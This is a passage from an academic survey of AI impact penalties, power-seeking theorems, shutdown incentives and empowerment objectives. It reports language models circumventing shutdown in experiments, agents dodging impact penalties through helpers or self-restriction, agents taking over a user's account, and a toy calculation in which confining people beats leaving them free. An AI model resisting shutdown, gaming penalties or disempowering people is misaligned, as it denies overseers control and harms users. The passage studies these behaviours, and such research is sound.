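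The choice of auxiliary goals matters even more. Suppose the designer weights them by how likely the user is to want each outcome, with 0.30 for A, 0.69 for B and 0.01 for C. The penalty for the takeover falls to 0.01, and the agent takes over the account unless λ is above 20. If the designer leaves C out because the user will never want it, the takeover carries no penalty. Weighting the goals by an accurate forecast of the user's wishes therefore makes the agent *more* willing to lock the user out. The method needs goals that nobody plans to give the agent, because the agent's ability to achieve those goals reflects the power it gains.

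A high weight also discourages useful work. Suppose the user asks the agent to connect a second disk, which earns a reward of 1 and makes a larger report possible. If that report has a tenth of the total weight, the penalty at λ = 20 is 2, so the agent refuses. Lindner and colleagues object more generally that an impact can be neutral or positive, and that measuring only its size doesn't distinguish these cases from harm. They add that the better an agent predicts the detailed effects of its actions, the more the penalty favors doing nothing.

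Turner gives a partial answer in an AI Alignment Forum post under the username TurnTrout, arguing that four numbers are enough to set a weight λ at which the agent chooses a reasonable, non-catastrophic plan on the first try. These could be the reward and penalty of one reasonable plan, plus the highest reward and the lowest penalty of any catastrophic plan. A designer who doesn't know these numbers can start with λ so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does something useful. This is safe if every catastrophic plan has a much larger penalty than some reasonable plan, say ten times as large.

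Whether this condition holds depends on the auxiliary goals. Suppose compressing had a small penalty of 0.1, because a compressed archive takes longer to open. With equal weights on A, B and C, lowering λ works well, because compressing becomes better than doing nothing just below λ = 8, while deleting and taking over the account do so only below λ = 3. But if C has a weight of 0.01, taking over the account becomes better than doing nothing just below λ = 100. The designer would then see the agent free all the space she asked for, but it would do so by taking over the account and locking the user out.

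*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) avoids the exchange rate between reward and impact by giving an agent five objectives in strict order of priority. Accepting human instructions comes first, then keeping the off switch accessible, then telling the truth. A version of attainable utility preservation based on the agent's beliefs comes fourth, and the task comes last. In the full-disk example, ranking impact strictly above the task makes the agent compress without any λ, because compressing has no penalty and earns more reward than doing nothing. But if compressing had a penalty of even 0.1, the same ranking would make the agent leave the disk full.

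### Building a helper

The penalty depends on what the agent itself could do, so an agent may avoid it by getting something else to act. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* describes a gridworld where a robot can assemble a second robot from parts. The first robot earns its task reward when either robot reaches a blue button, and the only auxiliary goal is for either robot to reach a red button.

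While the first robot builds the helper, its quickest way to get the red button pressed is still to walk there itself, so its attainable value for that goal doesn't change. It programs the helper to stand still for two turns and then act without restrictions. Switching the helper on carries no penalty either, because a helper that stands still can't affect how soon the first robot gets to the red button. From then on, the first robot does nothing, which never has a penalty under the stepwise baseline, whatever the helper does.

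Simulating further ahead blocks this trick if the simulation assumes that the first robot does nothing. The helper then can't tell the simulation from reality, so it has to behave the same way in both. But the helper can still do more than the first robot could. If the first robot walks past the red button, it incurs a penalty for gaining the ability to press it. A helper that takes no orders can walk past without adding to the penalty, so the penalty no longer limits gaining that ability, only pressing the button.

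Losses are harder to hide from the penalty. If the first robot gives its legs to the helper, the robot can no longer reach the red button and is penalized. The post concludes that helpers undermine attainable utility preservation, which is meant to limit an agent's power, more than relative reachability, which is meant to ensure the agent keeps enough power.

The agent doesn't need a helper, since any restriction on its own future actions can serve the same purpose. In the full-disk example, it could take over the account and install a program that permanently blocks the agent from running its own jobs. Its menu would then be {A, B}, the same as if it had done nothing. The penalty would be zero and the task reward 1, so this would beat compressing at every λ, even though the user would still be locked out.

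Commenters on the post disagreed about how to fix this. One argued that the penalty fails because it doesn't distinguish helpers from people, and that a robust measure would have to include details specific to the environment. Another replied that simple measures had already scaled to complex environments. The SafeLife experiments give that reply some support, but they didn't test for helpers.

A designer could make the task reward the only auxiliary goal. An agent that restricted itself to hide its gains would then also become worse at its own task, so it would have much less reason to do this. But a helper could still do the task while the agent stood by. This version also loses most of the protection against ordinary side effects. For example, an agent that designs viruses in a laboratory would be penalized for reading a textbook that made it better at the job, but not for letting a virus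 escape, unless the escape changed its ability to design viruses.

### Whose abilities the penalty preserves

Some harms don't change the agent's abilities. Suppose the agent could free enough space by deleting the user's account and settings. It would gain no abilities and could still write either report, so its menu would stay {A, B}. The user couldn't get into the machine and would have only B. The penalty is zero and the task reward is 1, so the agent prefers this to compressing at every λ. This failure doesn't require a helper or clever programming. *Be Considerate* and *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* also object to this method because the options it protects are the agent's own.

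In SafeLife the difference hardly matters, because only the agent can change the grid, and a green pattern it can no longer restore is lost to everyone. A defender of the method can extend this to shared environments where people can freely direct the agent. They can have it do anything it is still able to do, so preserving its abilities also preserves theirs. But the user whose account the agent has deleted can't give it instructions, so it doesn't help her that the agent could still write report A.

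## Power-seeking theorems

Attainable utility preservation penalizes an agent for changing how well it could pursue a set of goals. Turner and colleagues used nearly the same measure to predict what agents do when nothing discourages them from gaining abilities. Their theorems formalize instrumental convergence, the claim that some means, such as resources or survival, serve most final goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated that claim in 2012 and inferred that many intelligent agents would pursue those means.

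### Defining POWER

Turner and colleagues measure a state by how well an agent starting there could do on average, over some distribution of possible reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big].$$

This is the average attainable value with two adjustments. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for already being in *s*, which the agent can't influence. The factor in front keeps the number from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. An agent that could collect a reward of 1 at every later step, whatever its goal, would have a POWER of 1.

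In the theorems' main example, an agent can shut down, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right, and it cannot reverse its choice. Each room has an upper and a lower square. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay on either square or move between them. In the left-hand room, it can stay on the lower square, but if it moves to the upper one, it has to return at the next step.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. After shutdown the agent gets the same reward at every step, which averages 1/2. On the right it can pick the better of two squares, and the larger of two such numbers averages 2/3. The average for the left-hand room is between these two values, because an agent that prefers the upper square can be there only half the time.

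| Choice | POWER at γ = 0.9 | Share of goals for which it is best |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shut down | 0.50 | 24% |
| Go left | 0.59 | 29% |
| Go right | 0.67 | 47% |

The POWER figures for the rooms assume that the agent is on the lower square, and the last column assumes that it maximizes only its long-run average reward. Going right is best twice as often as shutting down because the right-hand room offers two places to settle and shutdown offers one.

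These percentages depend on how we drew the rewards. The theorems avoid this by taking any reward function and counting over every possible rearrangement of its rewards among the states. Suppose one state's options contain a copy of another's, meaning a set that matches the other's options after we swap some pairs of states. Then at least as many rearrangements give the first state more POWER than the second as give it less. A parallel theorem covers actions. If two actions lead to separate parts of the environment, and the options after the first contain a copy of the options after the second, then the first action is optimal for at least as many rearrangements as the second.

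The proof pairs up goals. Suppose a reward function makes going left strictly better than going right. Swapping each left-hand state's reward with that of its counterpart on the right makes going right strictly better, because the agent can do everything there that it could do on the left. Every goal that favours the left therefore has its own partner that favours the right, so at least as many goals favour the right as the left.

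Turner and colleagues also prove that if an agent maximises its long-run average reward and has at least three possible resting places, most rearrangements of its rewards favour ending up somewhere other than any given resting place. Shutdown is a resting place the agent can't leave, so these agents tend to avoid it.

### POWER as a ranking of menus

We can rewrite the definition of POWER in Kreps's form. Each policy that starts in *s* determines how much time the agent will spend in each state from the next step on, with later steps counting for less. Scaled to add up to 1, these amounts are a lottery *m* over states. The agent's menu *M*(*s*) is the set of all the lotteries it can bring about from *s*. For any goal *R*, the agent does as well as the best item on this menu, so for a finite set of possible goals with probabilities *p*(*R*),

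$$\text{POWER}(s) = \sum_{R} \; \max_{m \in M(s)} \Big[\, p(R) \sum_{z} m(z)\, R(z) \Big].$$

This is an additive representation with reward functions as its taste states. If there are infinitely many reward functions, an integral replaces the sum, as it does for Dekel and colleagues' menus of lotteries. The match is exact because dropping the current reward and rescaling turns the agent's visits into a lottery. Turner and colleagues compare their work with turnpike theory in economics but don't mention Kreps.

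It follows that POWER satisfies monotonicity and ordinal submodularity. A state whose menu contains another's has at least as much POWER for every distribution of goals, and we don't need to count rearrangements of rewards to show this. But monotonicity can't rank the two rooms, because they have no squares in common and so neither menu contains the other. Turner and colleagues can rank the rooms only because they treat every rearrangement of rewards as equally relevant.

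POWER also has the same ambiguity as Kreps's probabilities. Multiplying a reward function by ten doesn't change what the agent does, but it makes that goal count ten times as much in the average. Suppose three quarters of possible agents would gain 1 by going left and the rest would gain 10 by going right. Going right leads to more POWER, although most agents would go left. Turner's post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* has a similar mismatch, where about 91% of goals favour a path to a dead end over one that leaves a further choice.

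### Whose uncertainty

The agent here knows its own goal, so the average reflects only the observer's uncertainty about that goal, whereas in Kreps's example it reflects the diner's uncertainty about her own tastes.

Suppose there are 300 agents, 100 with each of the goals A, B and C, and we offer each of them {A, B, C} instead of {B}. The agents that want A or C would give up as much as 1 for the longer menu, and those that want B would give up nothing. The average is 2/3, which is also what a single agent with three equally likely taste states would give up. But none of the 300 agents values the longer menu at 2/3, and once we learn that an agent wants B, we have no reason to expect it to give up anything.

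Turner also points out in his post that agents don't gather POWER indefinitely, just as people don't earn money without ever spending it. An agent goes to its best item and takes it, even if this closes off everything else.

In the disk-space example, taking over the account gives the agent the most POWER. If the agent stays forever in whichever outcome it brings about, and each outcome's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, its POWER is 1/2 after deleting the archive, 2/3 after compressing it and 3/4 after taking over the account. Leaving the task reward aside, though, only an agent that wants C most has a reason to take over the account, because one that wants A or B most does just as well by compressing.

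### Power without a reward at every step

Tarsney drops the assumption that agents collect rewards step by step. Instead, agents maximise expected utility over final outcomes, and their utility functions are random in a weak sense. The draw favours no outcome in advance and rules out no utility function, and the agent is almost certainly not indifferent among all outcomes. Tarsney then asks which ways of comparing menus predict what such an agent will choose.

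| A menu gives more power than another if it contains | A random agent |
| --- | --- |
| The other menu and something more | Is more likely to choose it |
| The other menu within its interior | Almost certainly chooses it |
| A copy of the other menu, with outcomes swapped, and something more | Is at least as likely to choose it |
| Such a copy within its interior | Is more likely to choose it |

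One menu contains another in its interior if it extends beyond the smaller menu in every direction. From any option in the smaller menu, the agent can then shift a little more probability towards an outcome it likes. Extra money or computing power might come close to expanding a menu in this way, since both help with almost any goal. An agent that isn't indifferent among all outcomes will accept a small enough risk to get the larger menu.

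Swapping outcomes gives a weaker result. Suppose one path leads to X, Y and Z with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), and a second path lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). The first of these options is the first path's lottery with X and Y swapped. But every agent that prefers X to Y takes the first path, and every agent that prefers Y to X takes the second, so the odds are even.

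Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of menus can predict all of these choices. Suppose one menu lets an agent rule out any one of three outcomes and get the other two with equal chances. Another lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. An agent that is easy to please, with two outcomes worth 1 and one worth 0, values the first menu at 1 and the second at 4/5. An agent that is hard to please, with only one outcome worth 1, values them at 1/2 and 3/5, so it prefers the second menu. POWER does rank every pair of states, but only because it starts from a particular distribution of goals.

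Tarsney thinks that instrumental convergence predicts most about agents that could come close to absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power would have every option it could have with less power. Instrumental convergence predicts much less about agents in a world like the present one, where nobody can hope to come close to absolute power and pursuing power is usually risky.

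### Agents that are not optimal

Turner and colleagues' theorems are about optimal policies, which trained agents rarely have. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition. Its theorem covers any decision-making procedure that someone can redirect by changing its parameters.

Turner and Tadepalli's first example is a version of the video game Pac-Man in which the player is killed by a ghost, reaches a cherry or reaches an apple. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three endings in six ways. An agent that maximises utility dies in the two cases where death has the highest utility and survives in the other four. The same counting method works for less capable agents if swapping two of the utilities turns every assignment that leads to death into one that leads to survival. Turner and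 Tadepalli call such agents retargetable. They prove that if *n* different swaps do this, and never produce the same assignment twice, then at least *n* times as many assignments lead to survival as to death. An agent that chooses death under every assignment isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

Turner and Tadepalli suggest that better training methods make agents more retargetable. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an older learning algorithm never finds its way out of the first room, so changing the reward can't make it leave. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms can get a sword as well as the key in the first room. If it stays in the first room because the key is worth more, swapping the two rewards makes it leave. Turner and Tadepalli therefore speculate that sufficiently advanced training will produce agents that seek power in the real world. They add that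 their results needn't be worrying if the agent shares human interests, or if it is retargetable only over its immediate actions and not over final outcomes.

In May 2023, Turner added a note to his post about the earlier theorems. He still considered its narrow technical claims correct, but he called it "practically irrelevant to alignment" because it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do. He and Tadepalli explain in the 2022 paper that reward changes a network during training but doesn't ensure that the trained network will pursue reward in new situations. The share of reward functions that favour an action can therefore differ greatly from the share of trained agents that would take it. Turner regards the 2022 paper as more realistic on this point, but it too counts settings without identifying which ones developers are likely to use.

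### From most goals to actual agents

Bostrom inferred what agents will pursue from what would help them. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad separates the claim that something would help an agent from the claim that the agent will pursue it. In his 2026 paper on instrumental convergence, he argues that the theorems don't establish that agents will pursue power far enough to disempower humanity, which an argument for catastrophe needs to show.

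Thorstad first accuses Turner and colleagues of shifting the premise. Their results are about keeping options and avoiding shutdown. Resistance to shutdown makes a harmful agent harder to stop, but it doesn't explain why the agent would be harmful. Turner and colleagues do suggest that optimal agents will accumulate resources at others' expense, but only as a conjecture. The disk-space example supports Thorstad's objection. The takeover harms the user because we assumed that it locks her out. If she kept her access, the agent's menu would still be {A, B, C}, so its POWER would be the same.

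Thorstad's second objection is a thought experiment that replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but never leave. If Dreamland has 100 states with independent random rewards, and the two rooms are the only alternative, an agent that cares about its long-run average reward will choose Dreamland for at least 96% of goals. If the counting argument is sound, people can make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. If instead a sophisticated agent would notice that these states are much alike and value them about equally, then we can't predict much about what agents will do from the number of states, and the argument that they avoid shutdown loses its support too.

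Menu theory supports the second answer. If an agent has no preference between ways of counting sheep in any taste state, having 100 ways is worth no more than having one. A defender of the theorems can reply that most goals are about the outside world, and so distinguish many more states there than in Dreamland. That seems plausible, but it is an assumption about what agents want, and the theorems were supposed to hold without one.

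The last objection is that rearranging an agent's goals tells us little about the agent. Thorstad would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If we swapped the values he gives these outcomes, he would prefer to rob her, and if we added blackmail and murder to the options, many more rearrangements would favour a crime. But the existence of these rearrangements doesn't make him more likely to commit a crime. Their number matters only if training could easily have given an agent the rearranged goals. Turner and colleagues partly concede this when they note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

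Krakovna and Kramár (2023) tried to connect the theorems to training. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes their model, in which an agent reaches a situation unlike any in its training and can either shut down or carry on. Krakovna and Kramár assume that the agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that produces the right behaviour in training. If a reward function favours shutdown, swapping its reward for shutdown with its reward for a state the agent can keep returning to gives an equally likely reward function, which favours carrying on if γ is high enough. The more such states there are, the less likely the agent is to shut down.

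Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. He argues that a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one just because its training included no albino snakes. He is right that trained systems generalise from the situations in their training, but we can't infer from this how reliably they generalise to shutdown.

### Gallow's biases

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's desires are random, and still finds little support for Bostrom's conclusion. In this model, the agent has desires about complete ways the world could be, including how each outcome came about. An agent may therefore want a report to exist but prefer that nobody seize an account to write it. In a single choice between two acts, random desires are as likely to favour one as the other.

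Gallow finds three biases when the agent has more options or faces a series of choices. The agent leans towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires in many simple cases, and towards choices that allow more choices later. For example, suppose the agent sees five prizes, one a day, and the game ends when it takes one. It waits on the first day unless the first prize is the one it wants most, so it waits with probability 0.8.

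A bias towards further choices can lead an agent to risk its survival. Suppose an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of death. If it plays and survives, it gets the same choice again. An agent that adopts a complete plan at the start and sticks to it is much more likely to play than to take the safe option, because many more plans begin with playing. This result is compatible with Turner and colleagues' theorems, which also imply a bias towards survival only when surviving leaves the agent with more to choose from.

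Gallow also stresses that a bias toward an outcome need not make that outcome likely. Someone who picks a number up to a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but isn't likely to pick either. Having more options can also have drawbacks, since they take longer to consider and having more than other people may cause resentment.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) answers Gallow by deriving an incentive from premises about an agent's persistence, without any distribution over goals. It concedes that we can't make a prediction from an incentive's direction without knowing its size. Tarsney makes two points that also answer Gallow. An agent might be averse to seeking power, but if we know nothing about its goals, it is just as likely to be attracted to power, so the overall tendency could survive. And even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more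 than enough to worry about. Tarsney's point about near-absolute power seems the stronger reply, because a small bias matters less when one option is better for nearly every goal. But it applies only to an agent with a realistic chance of getting that much power.

### Would an agent that values its options spare people?

The LessWrong post *Optionality Preservation* claims that advanced agents have reasons to preserve the space of possible futures. If so, they might spare people, since nobody could bring people back. Turner and colleagues make a similar point about a vase, which optimal policies tend not to break immediately because that would reduce the available options. Gallow adds that an agent might face fewer choices in a world without people, because other deliberating agents tend to force it to make more decisions.

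But people can also take options away from an agent. Suppose an agent doesn't yet know its final goal. Any goal is worth 1 if the agent achieves it, and one in ten of its possible goals requires people. If the agent leaves people free, there is a 30% chance that they will switch it off before it can do anything. Leaving them free is worth 0.7, killing them is worth 0.9 and confining them is worth 1. If the chance of being switched off is only 5%, leaving them free is worth 0.95, which is better than killing them but worse than confining them. Even if some goals require people to be free, confining them is still the best option if the agent can release them later.

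A preference for flexibility could give an agent a reason to keep people alive, but in this example it gives the agent no reason to leave them in control. Even the reason to keep them alive disappears if the agent already knows its goal and that goal doesn't require people.

It also doesn't follow that agents seeking power will necessarily disempower people. Tarsney imagines a group ordering pizza in which everyone would go along with anyone else's suggestion, so each of them has absolute power over the toppings. Power becomes at least partly a contest when people want different things and won't defer to one another. Turner and colleagues say they don't yet understand formally when agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others. A designer who wants people to keep their options would have to reward the agent for those options directly, and several proposals try to do this.

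### Shutdown as a menu with one item

An agent that has been shut down can no longer influence what happens, so its menu contains only one lottery. Suppose, as Tarsney does, that the agent could get the same lottery by staying on and doing nothing. Then monotonicity requires it to rank staying on at least as high as shutting down, whatever its taste states are.

That comparison is an idealisation. If people would replace a switched-off agent with a better one, an agent that stays on and does nothing doesn't produce the same result as shutdown. Neither set of possible outcomes then contains the other, and an agent that cares about the task may prefer to be replaced.

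When language models resist shutdown in experiments, they seem to be trying to finish an assigned task under unclear instructions, which is a simpler motive than keeping options open. Thorstad discusses a study by Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models solved maths problems and learned partway through that their next request would trigger a shutdown. Three models from 2025, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When they were told to comply, the rates fell to 2% for o3, 0% for GPT-5 and 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance to a direct instruction is harder to attribute to unclear instructions. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by telling them how to shut themselves down.

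Thornley (2024) asked when an agent would leave its shutdown button alone. Suppose someone will press the button with probability 0.5, and the agent can lower this to 0.1 or raise it to 0.9. If staying on is worth 10 to the agent and being off is worth 4, then leaving the button alone is worth 7, lowering the probability is worth 9.4 and raising it is worth 4.6, so the agent lowers it. If the two values are swapped, the agent raises it.

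The theorem that Thorstad reports from Thornley's paper generalises this example. An agent that prefers what it expects if it stays on will reliably try to prevent the press, and one that prefers what it expects after shutdown will reliably try to cause it. The proof requires six assumptions:

- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- Its preferences are transitive.
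- It prefers higher chances of better things.
- It doesn't mind moving probability between things it is indifferent between.
- It plans ahead by predicting its own later choices.
- It cares about what follows from interfering with the button, but not about the interference itself.

Thorstad mainly objects that the theorem leaves out the request to shut down. He compares the agent to his dog, which wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. A request is evidence that carrying on may do harm. If the request lowers the value of staying on from 10 to 2 in our example, the agent will want someone to press the button. An agent that respects people's wishes may also object to ignoring a request, which violates the last assumption. Both replies work only if the agent already cares about what people want or about the harm they are warning against.

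Thornley's solution doesn't rely on this. He proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens until shutdown. Such an agent prefers two coins to one if it will be shut down at step five either way. But it has no preference between a trajectory that ends at step five and one that ends at step two, however many coins we add to either. This is more robust than making the two equal in value, because then a single extra coin would give the agent a reason to interfere with the button. However, the agent's preferences violate completeness, the assumption that the chooser can compare any two options. Kreps and Dekel and colleagues both make this assumption about menus.

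Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents this way in gridworlds with coins to collect and a button that postpones shutdown. They scored the agents on neutrality, which is highest when an agent brings about each possible episode length equally often, and on usefulness, the share of available coins an agent collects given the episode length. The agents came close to the maximum on both.

Thorstad objects that an agent can be perfectly useful by this definition while collecting only about half the coins it could. Suppose the agent can collect 1 coin before an early shutdown and 100 if it presses the button. An agent that always presses gets 100 coins, and a neutral agent gets 50.5 on average, but both receive a perfect score for usefulness. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. The training also removes the agent's preference for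 a longer trajectory, but a neutral agent still presses the button and postpones its shutdown half the time.

The proposal also doesn't cover power unrelated to survival. If the agent with the full disk will be shut down at the same time whatever it does, all four of its actions lead to trajectories of the same length. It can then compare them as usual, and taking over the account still earns 1 while compressing the archive earns 0.8.

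## Rewarding an agent for the options people have

An agent's options can't serve as a proxy for a person's if the agent can lock her out, as the takeover in the full-disk example showed. In experiments with simulated humans, situations that leave the agent with many options often leave the human with few.

### When the agent gains, the human often loses

Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, put a simulated human and an AI in a maze of 31 squares and calculated the POWER of each. The human first learned the best policy for each of its goals while the AI moved at random. The researchers then froze the human's policies and let the AI learn its best response for each of its own goals, because a powerful AI would probably learn so fast that people would seem to stand still. The human's POWER is therefore what the human gets by keeping its old policies after the AI has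 adapted to them.

When the AI and the human had unrelated goals, positions that gave the AI more POWER tended to give the human less. The table shows the correlation between the AI's POWER and the human's across all pairs of positions.

| | Can pass through each other | Can block each other |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted agents (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

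Blocking reduced the conflict between short-sighted agents, because both have more POWER when they aren't next to each other. It increased the conflict between far-sighted agents, and the AI had the most POWER where it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor. This advantage appeared quite abruptly once γ rose above about 0.9.

An earlier experiment in a room with nine squares varied how similar the human's and the AI's goals were. With identical goals, the two agents had identical POWER everywhere, and the human gained slightly more from having the AI in the central square than from standing there itself. With unrelated goals, the correlation between their POWER was about −0.5, and it stayed negative until the correlation between their goals reached about 0.2. So an agent's options can serve as a measure of a person's options if both want exactly the same things, but a designer who could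 count on that would have little need for the measure.

The correlations partly reflect the odd assumption that each goal gives a random reward to every pair of human and AI positions. This makes the human care where the AI is even when the human can walk straight through it. The trap in the corridor is better evidence, since people care about being able to get out.

### Empowerment

In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure of influence that doesn't mention goals at all. Empowerment is the most information that a person's actions can carry about later states:

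$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S').$$

Here *I*(*A*; *S*′) is the mutual information between her action *A* and the later state *S*′, or how many bits we learn about the state by finding out what she did. The maximum is over all the ways she could assign probabilities to her actions. If she has two actions that lead to different states for certain, her empowerment is 1 bit. If each action goes wrong one time in ten and produces the other's result, it is about 0.53 bits. If both lead to the same state, it is 0.

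Rewarding an agent for the options a person has might let it help her without knowing what she wants. In 2020 Du and colleagues built a helper that tries to maximise a simulated person's empowerment. Exact empowerment is hard to compute, so they used a proxy, the spread of the final states that the person reaches when she moves at random. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, replaced empowerment with simpler measures of choice. One counts the states that the agent being helped, the leader, can reach within *n* steps. Another uses the entropy of the leader's later state, which measures how unpredictable that state is. A helper can estimate both by watching the leader, without the simulator that Du's method needs.

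Franzmeyer and colleagues tried both methods in two small grids. In one, the leader can reach an apple only if the helper stands on a switch that holds a door open. In the other, the door is always open and the apple lies in a dead end, so the helper only has to keep out of the way. With a long horizon and enough weight on the future, their own helper held the door open in the first grid and stayed out of the way in the second. With a short horizon and the same weight on the future, it blocked the entrance to the dead end, where the leader would have had fewer places to go. This preserved the leader's options but kept it from the apple. With Du and colleagues' method, the helper opened the door only at a horizon of 3 steps and left the dead end clear only at a horizon of 1, so none of the three horizons tested worked in both grids.

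For larger games, Franzmeyer and colleagues measured the leader's choice only by the entropy of its next move. In a foraging game where two agents must stand on different sides of an apple to collect it, a helper rewarded for this entropy did about as well as one trained on the leader's own reward. In a game of tag, three such helpers protected the leader better than helpers trained on the leader's reward did. The researchers think this is because the leader's reward changes only when someone catches the leader, while its choice changes at every step.

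These results are encouraging, but the entropy measures reward some of the wrong things. A leader that knows exactly where it wants to go has a next-move entropy of 0, the same as one that is trapped. The entropy of later states also counts luck as choice. If a fair coin toss decides where someone ends up, that adds one bit of entropy, although she has no say in the result.

### Bystanders

An assistant that expands one person's options can reduce someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues tested this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), using random five-by-five grids with walls, boxes, a user and a bystander. They trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to help with the user's inferred goal. They compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. The table gives the share of 100 layouts in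 which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Pursues the user's inferred goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, an assistant that could only push ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. Assistants that could freeze the bystander did so whenever the bystander moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that empowerment gave an assistant less reason to do this than pursuing a goal did, because the empowerment calculation assumes the bystander moves at random, while a goal-directed assistant treats the bystander's movements as interference.

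The random assistant is a debatable baseline. In some layouts the bystander starts trapped in a corner, and a trained assistant leaves the blocking box where it is. That counts as disempowerment because an assistant that moved boxes at random would sometimes have let the bystander out. The percentages therefore mix cases where the assistant harmed the bystander with cases where it failed to help, and they don't show how much each bystander lost.

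Yang and colleagues also tried maximising the sum of both people's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% and didn't change significantly in the rest. The user's reward fell. An equal-weight sum is only one way to decide whose options matter more, and it allows a large gain for one person to offset another's loss of all their options.

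### Counting the goals a person can attain

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) measures power by the goals people can attain. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives most of the earlier paper's formulas from axioms. Heitzig and Potham's robot has no task of its own and doesn't try to learn what anyone wants, because people's goals change and their behaviour doesn't reliably reveal them. It models how each person would act if she had a given goal, and it tries to keep many goals attainable.

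A goal is a set of states. "Report A exists", for example, is the set of all states of the world in which someone has written report A. The possible goals must cover every state, so whatever happens, it is something a person might have wanted. A person's capability for goal *g* is

$$C_g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g,\\ 0 & \text{if the world ends at } s \text{ outside } g,\\ \gamma_h\, \mathbb{E}\big[C_g(s')\big] & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

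This is the probability that she attains the goal, discounted for delay. If γ<sub>h</sub> is 0.9 and she has an 80% chance of attaining the goal at the next step and no chance after that, her capability is 0.72. Other formulas also satisfy the axioms for capability, and Heitzig and Potham choose this one because it is the simplest.

The expectation depends on how the user would actually behave, how other people behave on average and what the robot will do, whereas attainable value assumes the best possible policy. If a backup exists but the user has never heard of it, she can't use it to write report A, so telling her about it raises her power even though no file has changed.

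To combine these capabilities into one number *W*, her power, Heitzig and Potham impose seven conditions:

- Power depends on how attainable the goals are, not on which goals they are.
- It varies continuously and rises when any capability rises.
- A goal that is equally attainable in two situations doesn't affect which of them gives more power.
- Adding a goal she can't attain changes nothing.
- Moving some capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power.
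- Discounting every capability by the same factor doesn't change which situation gives more power.
- If her life has two parts that don't affect each other, and each goal combines one aim from each part, her power is the sum of her power in the two parts.

The first four conditions force a sum over goals of some increasing function of capability, possibly rescaled at the end. The reliability condition makes that function convex, and the discounting condition makes it a power of *C* with an exponent ζ above 1. The final condition settles the rescaling. When two parts of life are independent, the capability for a combined goal is the product of the separate capabilities, so the sum over all combinations is the product of the two separate sums. A logarithm is what turns that product back into a sum. The result is

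$$W(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C_g(s)^{\zeta}.$$

Someone who can attain any one of *k* goals with certainty has log<sub>2</sub> *k* bits of power, so doubling the number of goals she can attain adds 1 bit.

The exponent ζ matters when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose one person can choose between two certain outcomes, and another can choose between two coin tosses, one between outcomes 1 and 2 and the other between outcomes 3 and 4. The first person has two goals with capability 1. The second has four goals with capability 1/2, because for each outcome she can pick a toss that produces it half the time. At ζ = 1 both sums are 2, so both people have 1 bit. At ζ = 2 the first sum is still 2, but the second is 4 × 1/4 = 1, so the first person has 1 bit and the second has none.

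Empowerment is 1 bit in both cases, since each person's action fully determines which half of the outcomes remains possible. Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2, partly because it makes the values symmetric. A person who fully controls which of *k* outcomes occurs has log<sub>2</sub> *k* bits, and at ζ = 2 a person who has no control while one is picked at random has −log<sub>2</sub> *k* bits.

The axioms leave open how finely to divide goals. Suppose we count report B in ten different formats as ten goals. A user who can write only B then has log<sub>2</sub> 10 = 3.32 bits, and one who can also write A has log<sub>2</sub> 11 = 3.46. Losing A now reduces the user's total by 0.14 bits, compared with a full bit before. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this distortion and suggest making every possible state a goal. The designer then no longer chooses which goals to list, but the result still depends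 on how finely the world model divides states.

### Adding up people

Similar axioms determine how to combine the power of several people. The total must treat everyone alike and rise with each person's power, and adding an all-powerful person must not change it. If we also require that moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raises the total, the formula is

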